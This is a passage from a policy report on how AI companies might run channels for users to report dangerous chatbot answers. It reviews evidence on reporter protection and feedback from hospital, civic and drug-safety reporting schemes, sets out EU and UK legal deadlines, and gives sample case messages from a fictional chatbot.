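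| Were you allowed to use AI for this? | Was this at home, at work or somewhere else? |

With the user's consent, the company can take her own messages from the conversation. Asking about warnings also gives engineers something they can fix. If most people who relied on a dangerous answer saw no warning, the company learns more from that than from a list of people who failed to check.

Careful wording won't reassure someone who expects the company to close her account. For that, the channel needs a promise, such as: "We will not use your report, or the conversation you send with it, to close your account, take legal action against you or inform your employer." The promise should cover reports of serious injury, which the aviation schemes leave out. It needs a few exceptions, and the form should list them before the person starts writing:

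- The reporter deliberately used the system to harm someone.
- Someone is in immediate danger, and the company needs to pass on details to get help.
- The law requires the company to hand over the information.
- The reporter knowingly made up the report.

The first exception should cover deliberate harm but not recklessness. People in the Spanish study often disagreed about how to classify an act they had watched on video, and a company would have only a transcript and a short account. The last exception should not apply to honest errors, such as the woman's report if her bleed turned out to have another cause.

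The company could still act on misconduct that it discovered in some other way, and users couldn't tell whether it had really found the misconduct that way. It could make the promise more credible by separating the staff who read reports from those who close accounts. The *Just culture assessment framework* from HSE, Ireland's national health service, similarly keeps incident investigations separate from line management so that staff don't see them as performance reviews. The company could also record what prompted each account closure, so that a user who appeals can have someone check whether the closure began with her report.

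A court could still order the company to hand over reports, and the company should disclose that risk on the form. Deleting names after follow-up, as NASA does, would reduce the risk.

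## Whether feedback makes people report again

A promise not to punish reporters gives them no reason to think that reporting works, but feedback might. Suppose the woman with the stomach bleed has reported her chatbot's advice. The company could confirm that her report arrived, later explain what its staff found and decided, and fix the fault and let her see that it had. Any of these might persuade her to report the next dangerous answer, but most studies mix them together or ask people about "feedback" without saying which kind.

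The weakest evidence comes from asking people what they want. Stronger studies tracked whether individual users reported again, and a few randomly assigned who got a reply or a repair. Those studies mostly cover reports of potholes, rubbish and drug side effects, so applying them to AI takes some care.

### What reporters say

Hospital staff often say that getting no reply discourages them. *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* describes 23 focus groups with 123 staff at three South African hospitals, held between September 2023 and July 2024. A nurse saw no point in reporting when the people who required the reports never replied. A doctor, who was reporting the same incidents as three years earlier, complained about the lack of action: "I filled in hundreds of PSIs [patient safety incident forms], but nothing has happened".

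A polite letter might have satisfied the nurse, who wanted an answer, but not the doctor, who wanted a change. The doctor had lost motivation but hadn't given up reporting, so complaints about feedback don't necessarily mean that people have stopped. Some staff didn't depend on feedback. A physiotherapist said they would report an incident nobody else had seen, just to keep a clear conscience.

In Finland, 42% of health professionals surveyed about drug side effects said some kind of feedback would further increase reporting, according to *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives*. Some also liked getting follow-up questions because these showed that somebody had noticed the report. But 84% said the possibility of such questions did not affect their willingness to report.

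Patients may care less about getting a reply than about protecting other people. *Medical students as adverse drug event managers, learning about side effects* includes a survey of 62 Dutch patients about reporting drug reactions. Fifty rated protecting others from a similar reaction as an extremely relevant reason to report. Only 13 said the same of a personal feedback letter, and 26 called the letter irrelevant or extremely irrelevant.

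Feedback may still be useful to them. Someone who reports to protect others will probably want to know whether her report protected anyone, and a letter may be her only way to find out. The patients were rating reasons to report in the first place, and a letter that wouldn't persuade someone to file a first report might still persuade her to file a second.

Some complaints about feedback also rest on very little experience of reporting. *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting*, a review of research on patients who report side effects, lists lack of feedback as a barrier in a Canadian interview study. Only two of the 15 people in that study had ever used the official reporting system.

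### An association that rests on five people

A survey can also check whether people who complain about feedback report less. Yalew and Yitayew (2021) did this in *Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, a survey of 291 staff at a hospital in Dessie, Ethiopia. They asked three questions about how often staff disclosed their own errors, and counted as high reporters only the 12.4% who answered "always" to all three.

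After adjusting for factors such as training and fear of legal penalties, staff who perceived a lack of feedback had about 0.3 times the odds of being high reporters. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 to 0.90, so the true difference could be anywhere from very large to small.

The evidence is weaker before adjustment. Of the 74 people who perceived a lack of feedback, 5 (6.8%) were high reporters, compared with 31 (14.3%) of the other 217. The confidence interval for the unadjusted odds ratio ran from 0.16 to 1.16, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The finding therefore depends on the adjustment and on the answers of five people.

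It's also unclear what feedback these staff had in mind. Since 94.2% said the hospital had no reporting form, most can't have been waiting for a reply to one. They may have meant that the hospital took little interest in errors, which could discourage disclosure for many reasons besides a lack of feedback.

### The SAFE Loop

An American hospital programme tried to change several of those reasons at once. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes its six parts:

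1. Nurses say which safety problems on their unit matter most.
2. The unit chooses one problem to concentrate on.
3. Nurses learn to write more informative reports.
4. The programme's staff prompt nurses to report the chosen problem for a set period.
5. Investigators look for its causes, using a standard procedure.
6. Nurses hear what they found and what the unit will change.

The developers tried it twice at Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, with very different results.

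| | First test, 2019 | Later pilot, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Two units, with 78 and 103 nurses | One unit, which grew from 26 to 59 full-time nurses |
| Reports counted | All incidents | Medication incidents |
| Reports before | 4 a week | 48 in six months |
| Reports during | 10 a week | 41 in six months |
| Near misses, as each test defined them | 6.25% before, 47% during | 79% before, 83% during |
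| Time per report | Not measured | 10 minutes before, 15.5 during |

Reporting rose during the first test, but feedback may not have been the cause. Most of the increase was in reports of near misses, which went from about one a month to nearly five a week. The programme's staff had specifically asked for near misses, and the count during the test covered only seven weeks, so the nurses may have been responding to the requests, the attention or the novelty.

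In the pilot, reports fell even though the unit was growing. The two sets of near-miss figures aren't comparable because the first test counted only unsafe conditions and errors that never reached a patient, while the pilot also counted errors that reached a patient without causing harm. Under the first test's definition, the pilot's share of near misses would have fallen from 36% to 27%.

The developers suspect the pilot gave nurses an easier way to speak up. Investigators interviewed them in small groups about the chosen problem, errors at the unit's automated drug cabinet. The investigation identified 21 causes, of which 17 came only from interviews with nurses and one only from a report. Nurses may have felt safer talking to a neutral outsider than writing something their supervisor would read. Some also saw interruptions at the cabinet as too ordinary to report.

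The timing of feedback may also have mattered. In the first test, staff discussed new reports and their causes with nurses every week. In the pilot, the team told nurses that it had received and appreciated their reports, but the written plan for fixing the problem came only after the investigation. That would fit the idea that thanking people encourages reporting less than telling them what has changed. But the tests differed in many other ways, and neither had a comparison group.

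A randomised trial of the programme in 20 nursing units should provide better evidence. It was due to finish in July 2025, according to a copy of its registry record from Syfrah (2022), but the researchers don't appear to have published any results by early December 2026. They planned to search patients' records for medication errors, which could show whether a rise in reports comes from people reporting a larger share of errors or just from more errors. But units in the programme get all six parts, so even a clear success wouldn't show how much the feedback contributed.

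### FixMyStreet and the second report

Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, followed individuals from one report to the next on FixMyStreet, a British website. Users mark a local fault on a map and describe it, and the site forwards the report to the local council. The data covered 399,364 reports from 154,957 people between 2007 and 2013. More than half of those people had reported only once.

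Of users whose first reported problem was marked as fixed, 24.1% sent another report, compared with 13.6% of all other users. This comparison is misleading because anyone can mark a problem as fixed, and in about 80% of cases the original reporter did so. Someone who returns to update an old report is already more engaged than someone who never comes back.

Sjoberg and colleagues therefore left out everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. To ensure that the fix came before the second report, they counted a fix only if the council or another user had marked it within 35 days, and a second report only if it came after those 35 days and within a year of the first. They also compared only people in areas where another user had previously marked a problem as fixed, so that everyone had some chance of having their problem marked as fixed.

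Their statistical model accounted for the council, the date, the type of problem and whether the reporter had attached a photo. They used the photo as a sign of how committed the reporter was to begin with.

| Comparison | Reported again, first problem not marked fixed | Reported again, first problem marked fixed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, no controls | 13.6% | 24.1% | 77% |
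| Own fixes left out, with controls | 11.6% | 18.2% | 57% |
| The same, for an average user | 11.3% | 17.4% | 54% |

The 57% in the middle row is the study's main result. It means an increase of 6.6 percentage points, so about seven more people reported again for every 100 whose problem was fixed. *Local government*, a summary by mySociety, the charity that runs the site, gives 54%, which matches the bottom row.

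Leaving out people who marked their own fixes solves one problem, but it would also exaggerate the effect by removing some of the most engaged reporters from the comparison group. If the council marks a problem as fixed first, an engaged reporter has no need to do it herself, so she stays in the study. If the council forgets to update the site, an equally engaged reporter may mark the fix herself, and the researchers then leave her out. When Sjoberg and colleagues reran the model with these people included and counted as having no fix, the association was smaller but still strong.

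Other differences between the groups could explain part of what remains. A clear, courteous report may be more likely to get a repair, and its writer may be more likely to report again. A photo is only a rough sign of such a report. Some people may also report small faults that are common and easy to fix. The association barely changed when the researchers controlled for 187 detailed types of problem, but problems of the same type, such as two potholes, can still differ greatly in how hard they are to repair.

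The researchers counted 4,134 people as having no fix because their problems were marked as fixed only after the 35 days. If late repairs also encourage people to report again, the study underestimates the effect.

The effect on long-term use is less certain. Sjoberg and colleagues describe the effect of a first fix on a person's total number of reports as small, but the coefficient in their table, 0.684, would mean nearly twice as many reports over the rest of the year.

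Only 3,655 people in the restricted comparison had a fix marked within 35 days. Applying the study's percentages to the groups with and without such a fix suggests that more than nine in ten of the people who reported again had not seen one. A fix seems to make people more likely to report again, but a sense of duty or another pothole may lead them to do so without one.

The study measures the effect of repairs rather than the effect of messages about them. When someone else marked a problem as fixed, the site emailed the person who had reported it, so people usually got the repair and the news together. They might also have seen the filled pothole before reading the email. The comparison group got messages too, because the site automatically emailed people after 28 days if nobody had marked their problem as fixed.

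### Messages and photographs in Boston

Boston's city government messaged users of its reporting app when workers had completed the jobs those users had requested. *The Urban Commons* (2019) found that these messages increased reporting for up to 14 months but did not lead people to report problems across a wider area. The increase suggests that telling people about a repair can encourage more reporting than the repair alone, since some of them might never have gone back to look.

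Showing people the work done on their requests may increase reporting further. Buell, Porter and Norton (2021), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, used data from a Boston app to study what happened when the city sent people photographs of workers dealing with their requests. People who received photographs submitted 60% more requests than those who did not, according to *Show Me, Don’t Tell Me*, a summary by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research.

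The size of that difference is hard to interpret unless the city chose at random who received photographs. Someone who sends in 20 requests has more chances to receive one than someone who sends in a single request. People who report graffiti may also get more photographs than people who report a noisy drain, because graffiti is easier to photograph. Either pattern could exaggerate the effect of the photographs.

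### Randomised repairs and replies

In *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) avoided this difficulty with an experiment in Buenos Aires. Trucco worked with the city government to repair more of the broken pavements that residents had complained about, at randomly chosen places and times. A repair led to about 20% more complaints about other problems on that block and the neighbouring ones, mostly within a month.

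But the extra complaints came from other people, most of them from residents who had not complained at any time since January 2013, when the records began to identify people. The original complainants wrote again only if something was wrong with the repair.

The residents seem to have learned something about the city, not just remembered other broken things. Repairs by utility companies also brought workers into the street but had no effect on complaints. Faster repairs led to more complaints than slower ones.

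The Buenos Aires experiment weakens the claim that a fix brings the same person back. FixMyStreet's users may have returned partly because they were already inclined to, an explanation that randomisation rules out in Buenos Aires. The original complainants there may already have expected the city to act, or may have had no other problem to report. The experiment is a better reason to publicise fixes than to expect more reports from the people whose complaints led to them.

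Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, recruited residents of Kampala, Uganda's capital, to report on the city's rubbish collection by free text message. For a randomly chosen group, the city both told residents that it had received and used their reports and drew up weekly plans to act on those residents' reports.

The responses increased useful reports over several months among the people who had been reporting longest, but increased low-quality reports among more recent recruits. Buntaine and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that responses would increase reporting. They interpret the pattern as people gradually revising their beliefs about whether the city would act, just as the woman in the earlier illustration lowered her estimate after each silence. The early and late recruits had also joined under different arrangements, so experience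 may not be the only reason for the difference.

Public recognition did not increase reporting in Kampala, where a local leader announced the reporters' names to the community. It may work elsewhere, since Buntaine and colleagues cite research by Gallus in which symbolic badges increased the retention of Wikipedia's volunteer editors by 20% over a year. Editors learn from a badge that somebody values their work, but unlike people who report a chatbot, they can already see the results of that work on the page.

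### Letters to doctors who report side effects

To test the effect of letters alone, Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011), in *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, randomly divided 151 Swedish clinics into two groups and sent one group three letters during 2008. Each letter described a recent case and explained what to report and how. The letters were reminders to everyone at the clinic rather than replies to people who had reported.

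The clinics that received letters sent 79 reports and the others sent 52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). One clinic sent 20 of the 79. The letters may have improved what people chose to report, because the clinics that received them sent 37 reports of the kinds Swedish rules require, compared with 15 from the others. That is also uncertain, because the same clinics were already ahead by 30 to 19 the year before.

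The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, and few people saw the letters. Among people who answered a questionnaire, only 29% at clinics in the first group remembered receiving one, compared with 19% at clinics that were not supposed to get any. Johansson and colleagues suggest that detailed feedback to the doctor who reported might work better.

An earlier trial in western Sweden tested whether more detailed feedback made doctors more likely to report again. When doctors there reported a side effect in early 2006, 66 received the usual feedback and 49 also received information about the drug from a regional information centre. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to the two groups by workplace. Over roughly the next six months, 39% of the doctors who got the extra information reported more than once, compared with 22% of the others (P = 0.039).

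Of these studies, this trial comes closest to testing whether a better reply makes the same person report again. But the difference would no longer have been statistically significant if one or two more doctors in the group with the usual feedback had reported again. Both groups received a reply, so the trial compares a fuller answer with an ordinary one and doesn't show how getting no reply would have affected later reporting.

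The extra information may also have worked as a reward. A doctor who learns more about a drug can use that knowledge with the next patient, whether or not her report changes anything. For the woman with the stomach bleed, the equivalent would be clear advice on which painkillers to discuss with her doctor, as well as a description of how the company had changed its chatbot.

### Separating a receipt, an explanation and a fix

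None of these studies compares a receipt with silence, an explanation with a receipt, and a fix with an explanation. The closest comparisons support some kinds of feedback more than others.

| What the reporter gets | Closest evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| A receipt or thanks | The SAFE Loop pilot, where thanks and prompts accompanied a fall in reports | Shows little, because so much else changed |
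| An explanation | The Swedish trial of fuller feedback, with 39% reporting more than once against 22% | Randomised, but small, and the extra information was about the drug |
| A fix, with news of it | FixMyStreet, with 18.2% reporting again against 11.6% | Large, but not randomised |
| A fix that neighbours can see | Buenos Aires, with about 20% more complaints | Randomised, but the increase came from other people |
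| Replies and action together | Kampala, with more useful reports from the longest-serving reporters | Randomised, but does not separate the replies from the action |

A receipt alone probably has the least effect. It doesn't indicate whether anyone will act, so the woman's estimate of p should hardly change. It could still delay the moment when she takes silence to mean failure, which matters if an investigation takes months.

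The evidence favours fixing the problem and telling the people who reported it, and is weaker for doing only one of these. An explanation without a fix is the hardest case to judge. If the company tells a user that it can't reproduce the fault, she may appreciate the effort or conclude that reporting is pointless. These studies don't show which is more likely.

Telling people about a fix matters more for AI than for potholes. A resident and her neighbours can see that a pothole is gone, but a chatbot user will rarely notice a fix unless the company tells them.

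An AI company could test how much that message matters by fixing faults as usual and randomly choosing which reporters to tell immediately and which to tell six months later. Until the second group was told, any difference in how many people reported again would be due to the message, not the repair. If people returned at the same rates as on FixMyStreet, a test with about 460 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

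Testing whether a receipt makes people report again would require a much larger trial. If receipts raised the share of people who reported again from 11.6% to only 13.6%, the company would need about 4,300 people in each group to detect the increase. It would also need to wait long enough for them to have something else to report.

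## What a channel should send back to reporters

A company has to decide what to put in its replies before it can test whether they bring people back. Many hospitals get this wrong by publishing safety news for all their staff but never writing to the nurse or doctor who sent in the report. Some nurses call the last stage of reporting, when the hospital should update the reporter, a "black hole", according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website.

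### Newsletters and personal replies

In 2009, British researchers published a review of 23 hospital reporting systems from several countries. They also interviewed 19 safety experts from healthcare, aviation, shipping, rail and energy, and sorted feedback into five kinds. The table applies these five kinds to the case of the nurse who typed 50 instead of 5.0 into an infusion pump.

| Kind of feedback | After the nurse's report |
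|---|---|
| An immediate answer to the reporter | Someone thanks her and asks for details |
| Quick action against the danger | The ward stops using that pump |
| Safety news for all staff | A newsletter warns about dosing errors |
| Progress and outcome, for the reporter | Someone tells her what the investigators found |
| A lasting improvement | The hospital buys pumps that reject extreme doses |

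More than 90% of the systems published newsletters or similar news, and 70% could act quickly on a new report. Only nine of the 23 (39%) told reporters what happened to their reports. Ordinary hospitals probably do worse, because the researchers chose systems that had published accounts of using reports to improve care. The researchers relied largely on expert opinion and said that nobody yet knew which kinds of feedback worked best.

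A newsletter doesn't make up for the lack of a personal reply. For *Incident reporting systems*, Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016) interviewed 85 staff in two divisions of a Canadian teaching hospital that used the same reporting software. In general internal medicine, reporters rarely heard anything. "We hit a send button and I never hear about it again," one nurse said. A doctor who reported a deeply upsetting event and got no answer said that was probably why they hadn't used the system again.

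Staff in obstetrics and newborn care could name changes that followed from their reports. One nurse reported a problem with the call bells, saw the hospital fix it soon afterwards, and felt that "these people are listening to us". Hewitt and colleagues call a repair like this the best feedback possible. The division had a newsletter called "Closing the Loop", but another nurse found it "very general" and said it told people little about their own reports. The divisions differed in other ways, such as whether doctors and nurses trained together, so the interviews can't show how much feedback contributed to the better mood in obstetrics.

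Newsletters also tend to cover the most serious events. At a Dutch children's intensive care unit with a monthly newsletter, a nurse quoted in *Exploring patient safety culture and opportunities for improvement* wanted to hear about "the little things" as well.

An AI company's closest equivalent to a newsletter is the list of changes it publishes with a new version. If the woman with the stomach bleed reads there that her chatbot now gives "safer health answers", she can't tell whether anyone looked at her report or whether the change covers warfarin.

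### Twenty reports and one reply

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form that OpenAI offers people in the European Union for reporting content. For *OpenAI fails to act in the European Union*, CCDH created a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. On 17 September it reported 20 of the chatbot's answers, one at a time, and then watched the account's email inbox for two weeks.

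OpenAI replied once, on 24 September. It did not say which of the 20 reports it was answering, promise any change to the chatbot, or explain how to take the matter further.

All 20 reports in this small test came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have handled them together and meant its reply to cover them all. CCDH would have missed any confirmation shown only on screen, and it couldn't see whether OpenAI acted on the reports without telling anyone. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI's reply should have included a case number so that the recipient could match it to a report.

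Social media users have also had trouble finding out what happened to their reports. PEN America interviewed Kristiana de Leon, a city council member in Washington state, who sometimes reported one Facebook post under four categories and got a single note back. She wondered whether one report had cancelled another. Facebook's owner, Meta, told PEN America that it always informs users of the final outcome, but in PEN America's tests, some reports had no updated outcome after more than a year.

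### What the law already requires

The clearest legal rules on answering reporters protect people at work. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the EU's whistleblower law, defines feedback as "information on the action envisaged or taken as follow-up" and the grounds for that follow-up, so a letter that only thanks the reporter would not qualify.

Companies with 50 or more workers must acknowledge a worker's report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. If they don't acknowledge it, the three months start when the seven days run out. Authorities that receive reports have similar limits, but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. They must also tell the reporter the final outcome of any investigation. If they close a report because it is minor or repeats an old one, they must explain why.

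These rules could help an engineer at an AI company if her report concerns a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. They could not help the woman with the stomach bleed, because she learned of the fault as a customer.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text the Council of the EU published in 2022, lets anyone notify a hosting service (a company that stores information for its users) about content they consider illegal. If the notice includes contact details, the company must confirm receipt and later send its decision, both "without undue delay". When it sends the decision, it must also explain how to challenge it and disclose any use of automated processing.

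Online platforms, which store their users' content and spread it to the public, must also give the person who sent the notice at least six months to complain about the decision. She can also go to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision isn't binding on either side.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to what a chatbot writes. The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, but a chatbot's answers come from the company's model. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, therefore conclude that the answers don't meet the definition, although users' prompts and the custom chatbots they build do. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) notes the same problem but favours applying the DSA to chatbots anyway, partly because of its notice procedures.

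Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks* argues instead that chatbots store prompts, so the companies behind them are already hosts and must accept notices. The wording of the notice rule allows this reading, because it refers to items of information on the service without specifying who wrote them.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the status of the chat function remains open. The extra duties that come with the designation start in January 2027 and include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers, but not personal replies to people who report a harm.

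OpenAI already accepts notices about ChatGPT. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* links to a form for reporting illegal content and says the company aims to answer users' queries in a "timely and proportionate manner", but gives no number of days. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among the services it covers. Staff close a report without further action if they find that the content breaks neither the law nor OpenAI's terms, but the letter doesn't mention whether they tell the reporter.

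Even if the DSA applies to chatbots' answers, it probably wouldn't help the woman, because bad advice about painkillers can be dangerous without being illegal. The same limit makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke the law in CCDH's test. If all 20 reports were valid notices of illegal content, OpenAI had to send a receipt and a decision for each, but some of the answers may have been harmful and still legal.

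The UK's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. According to a draft code from the regulator, Ofcom, the Act sets duties on reporting content and handling complaints for services where users encounter each other's content. A separate code covers search services, so whether a chatbot falls under the Act depends on what it does. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, last updated in July 2026, commits the company to complying. But the Act's duties concern illegal content and content harmful to children, and the duties on content harmful to children don't cover the woman, who is in her sixties.

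| Rule | Receipt | Answer | Does it cover the ibuprofen report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower directive, report to an employer | 7 days | 3 months after the receipt | No, she doesn't work for the company |
| Whistleblower directive, report to an authority | 7 days, with a few exceptions | 3 months, or 6 in justified cases | No, for the same reason |
| DSA, notice to a host | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | Probably not, since the advice was probably legal |
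| DSA, independent dispute body | No set time | 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | Probably not, since it covers only platforms' decisions |

### Seven messages and their deadlines

A company could still copy the deadlines. EU legislators expect a firm with 50 workers to acknowledge reports within a week and answer them within three months. A large AI company receives far more reports than such a firm, but it also has far more staff, and software that can send a receipt in seconds.

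Some of the deadlines below come from these laws or from NASA's aviation reporting system. The rest have no model in either, so they are judgements about what a reporter could reasonably expect.

| Message | What it should contain | Time limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Case number, date, copy of the report, whether anyone has read it, date of the next message | At once, or 7 days if staff have to send it | Whistleblower directive |
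| Classification | Type and urgency, any change to the type she chose, which team or organisation has the report | 5 working days | NASA's limit for a first reading |
| Questions | Each question, why it matters, when to answer by, what happens if she doesn't | 14 days after the report | Judgement, because memories fade |
| Decision | What staff found, what they will do and why, whether a person or software decided, how to object | 3 months, or 6 with an explanation of the delay | Whistleblower directive |
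| Change | What changed, in which products and versions, from what date, how staff tested it, what still goes wrong | 7 days after release | Judgement |
| Result of an objection | Who looked again, what they decided and why, where else she can complain | 6 months to object, then 90 days for an answer | DSA rules on complaints and dispute bodies |
| Return of the fault | When it came back, in which versions, what to avoid meanwhile, whether the case is open again | At once if dangerous, otherwise 7 days after staff confirm it | Judgement |

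Most reporters would not get all seven. Someone who reports a minor fault needs a receipt and a decision, and the company can put the classification in one of them.

The receipt gives the reporter proof that she reported and a date by which to expect a reply, so she has no reason to take earlier silence as a sign that her report was ignored. The company then has to reply by that date, or explain the delay and give her a new one. Otherwise, the receipt will have made her disappointment worse.

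If the channel tells the reporter how staff classified her report, she can correct a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix. According to OpenAI's letter, staff sometimes find a different kind of violation from the one the reporter chose, and act on that instead. That is sensible, but they should tell her. If staff have filed an injury under "unhelpful answer", she is the person most likely to notice. She also needs to know if the report has gone to another organisation, so that she doesn't wait for an answer from the wrong one. The whistleblower directive requires authorities to tell reporters about such a transfer without delay.

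A question can sound like an accusation, so the company should explain why it is asking. "How much ibuprofen did you take?" might suggest that the reporter took too much, unless the company adds that it wants to know whether its advice is dangerous at ordinary doses.

A channel should give reasons for its decision because "we found no violation" could mean several things. Staff may have been unable to reproduce the answer. They may have reproduced it and thought it acceptable, or agreed it was a fault but decided not to fix it yet. The woman could respond to each differently, by sending more detail, objecting, or avoiding the chatbot for medical questions.

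Under the DSA, a host that removes a user's content must tell that user which facts it relied on, which rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. This is a good model for the reasons a channel should give reporters, but the DSA entitles reporters only to the decision, information about how to challenge it and a note of any automated processing.

When a channel tells a reporter about a change, it should include a version number and a test result, because a repaired chatbot may still occasionally give the bad answer. The change may also reach the company's own app months before it reaches other companies' products that use the same model. If the company announces a fix without these details and the reporter then gets the same bad answer, she will probably conclude that the company lied.

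An objection is of little use if the person who handled the case also reviews the objection. The DSA doesn't let platforms decide complaints by automated means alone, and a company could go further by giving each objection to someone who did not work on the case.

None of the laws above has an equivalent of the last message, which tells reporters that a fault has returned. Hospitals have reason to keep checking after a repair, as Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston did to make sure that improvements lasted. AI companies have more reason to do so, because a new version of a model can accidentally undo an old fix. With the reporter's consent, the company can keep the reported conversation as a test and run it on each new version.

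PEN America recommends a single page where users can see the status and outcome of each report, the usual waiting time, and whether a person or software reviewed it. Users could also appeal there. The model is YouTube's page for tracking copyright claims, which PEN America found better than YouTube's page for abuse reports. PEN America also suggests hiding the harmful content until the user chooses to see it.

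When a report concerns health, the email announcing a new message should contain only the case number and a link, in case a relative reads it. An anonymous reporter could open the same page with a case number and passphrase. The company should also answer in the reporter's language. OpenAI uses translation tools to read messages in other languages but replies in English, although the same tools could translate the reply.

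### When the company can't tell everything

A full answer can sometimes expose another person, help an attacker or affect a court case. These risks justify leaving out particular details, but they rarely justify sending no reply, because a case number, a date and the name of a team reveal almost nothing.

Privacy limits what a company can tell anyone other than the user. If the woman's son reports the ibuprofen answer after seeing it on her phone, the company can't discuss her conversation with him unless she agrees, but it can tell him that it tested the question and changed the chatbot. Reporters' privacy needs protection too. PEN America describes how Renée DiResta, a researcher, asked Twitter to take down photographs of her baby that people were using to harass her, and Twitter passed her private details on to the harassers. Under the DSA, a host that restricts a user's content may tell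 that user who sent the notice only where strictly necessary.

Security is usually a reason to delay a full explanation. If a researcher reports a phrase that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, describing the company's new filter could help other people get around it. The company can still confirm the flaw, tell her how serious it is and give a date for a fuller explanation. Without a date, she can't tell whether the company is being cautious or neglecting her report.

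Replying is harder if the woman might sue, because the company's lawyers won't want an employee to write that the chatbot caused her bleed. Staff can instead describe only what the product did, for example that it left out a warning. But that could also help her in court, so the lawyers may object to it too. The company can at least tell her who has the report and whether the product has changed. If it stops writing whenever someone mentions an injury, the people with the most serious reports won't hear back.

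A company that receives too many reports to write each reply individually can still answer every reporter. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports a month. At five minutes each, personal replies would take 833 hours. If the reports concern 400 faults, staff could spend half an hour writing a careful explanation of each fault, 200 hours in all, and software could send it to everyone who reported that fault, with their own case number. Staff would still have to answer anyone whose case differed from the rest. Under the whistleblower directive, countries can let overloaded authorities deal with serious reports first, but the deadline for feedback stays the same.

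A channel can automate its receipts, as long as they don't imply that someone has read the report. If software makes the decision, the channel should tell the reporter and offer a review by a person.

| Reason for holding back | What the company can still write |
|---|---|
| Another person's privacy | "We can't discuss someone else's conversation. We tested the question you sent and changed how our chatbot answers it on 3 May." |
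| Security | "We have confirmed the flaw and consider it serious. We will explain the fix by 30 June, once all our products have it." |
| A lawsuit | "We can't comment on the cause of your injury during the court case. Our medical safety team has your report and will tell you if we change the product." |
| Too many reports | "So far 212 people have reported this fault. We are investigating the reports together and will send you the result by 1 June." |
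| A decision by software | "Our software closed this report because it matches a fault we fixed on 3 May. Reply if you would like a person to check." |

### A sample set of messages

Suppose the woman had used Fennel, a fictional chatbot whose maker follows this plan. It recommended ibuprofen on 18 February. On 1 March, after leaving hospital, she reported the answer and agreed to share the conversation. Her case page would show these messages.

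> 1 March: We have your report
>
> Your case number is F-20417. A copy of your report about the answer Fennel gave you on 18 February is below. This message is automatic, and nobody has read your report yet. Someone will read it and write to you by 8 March. If you still feel unwell, we recommend contacting a doctor without waiting for our reply.

> 4 March: Who has your report
>
> Amina, from our medical safety team, read your report today. You filed it under "wrong answer". We have moved it to "advice followed by serious injury", so we will deal with it sooner. Please tell us if that is a mistake. We expect to send you a decision by 1 June.

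> 9 March: Two questions
>
> How much ibuprofen did you take, and for how many days? We want to know whether Fennel's advice is dangerous at ordinary doses. Has a doctor told you that ibuprofen caused the bleed? That would help us judge how urgent the problem is. You don't have to answer. If we don't hear from you by 23 March, we will carry on with what we have.

> 12 April: Our decision
>
> Fennel's answer was unsafe, and we are going to fix the fault. We repeated your conversation 50 times with Fennel 4.2, the version you used. It recommended ibuprofen without a warning 31 times. When we mentioned warfarin just before asking about the knee, it left out the warning only once. We think Fennel fails to account for medicines that people mentioned much earlier. Our tests can't show whether the ibuprofen caused your bleed. Amina and two engineers made this decision. If you disagree with any of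 it, you can reply by 12 October. Someone who has not worked on your case will look at it again and answer within 90 days.

> 4 May: What we changed
>
> Yesterday we released Fennel 4.3 in our app and on our website. It now checks the whole conversation for medicines before it suggests a painkiller. In the same test, it left out the warning twice in 50 conversations, so the fault is much rarer but not gone. We still recommend checking with a pharmacist. Some other companies' products still use Fennel 4.2, and we have told those companies about the fault.

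> 18 August: The fault came back
>
> We released Fennel 4.4 on 14 August. Yesterday we found that it left out the warning in 18 of 50 conversations, and this morning we went back to Fennel 4.3. If you asked Fennel about painkillers between 14 and 18 August, please check the answer with a pharmacist. We have reopened your case and will write again by 15 September.

The April message would be harder to write if the staff could not reproduce the fault. They would have to explain why they were changing nothing and avoid suggesting that she had made the fault up.

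> 12 April: Our decision
>
> We can see in your conversation that Fennel recommended ibuprofen without a warning. We told Fennel 4.2 about the warfarin and then asked the same question, 50 times in all, and it gave the warning every time. A test of this size can easily miss a fault that appears once in 50 conversations. We are not changing Fennel now because we don't yet know what to change. We will keep your report and write to you if we find the cause. If you think we tested the wrong thing, you can reply by 12 October.

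She might notice that the staff had asked about the knee right after mentioning warfarin, whereas she had talked about other things for an hour in between. If she objected and the reviewer found she was right, the company would write again.

> 10 May: We have changed our decision
>
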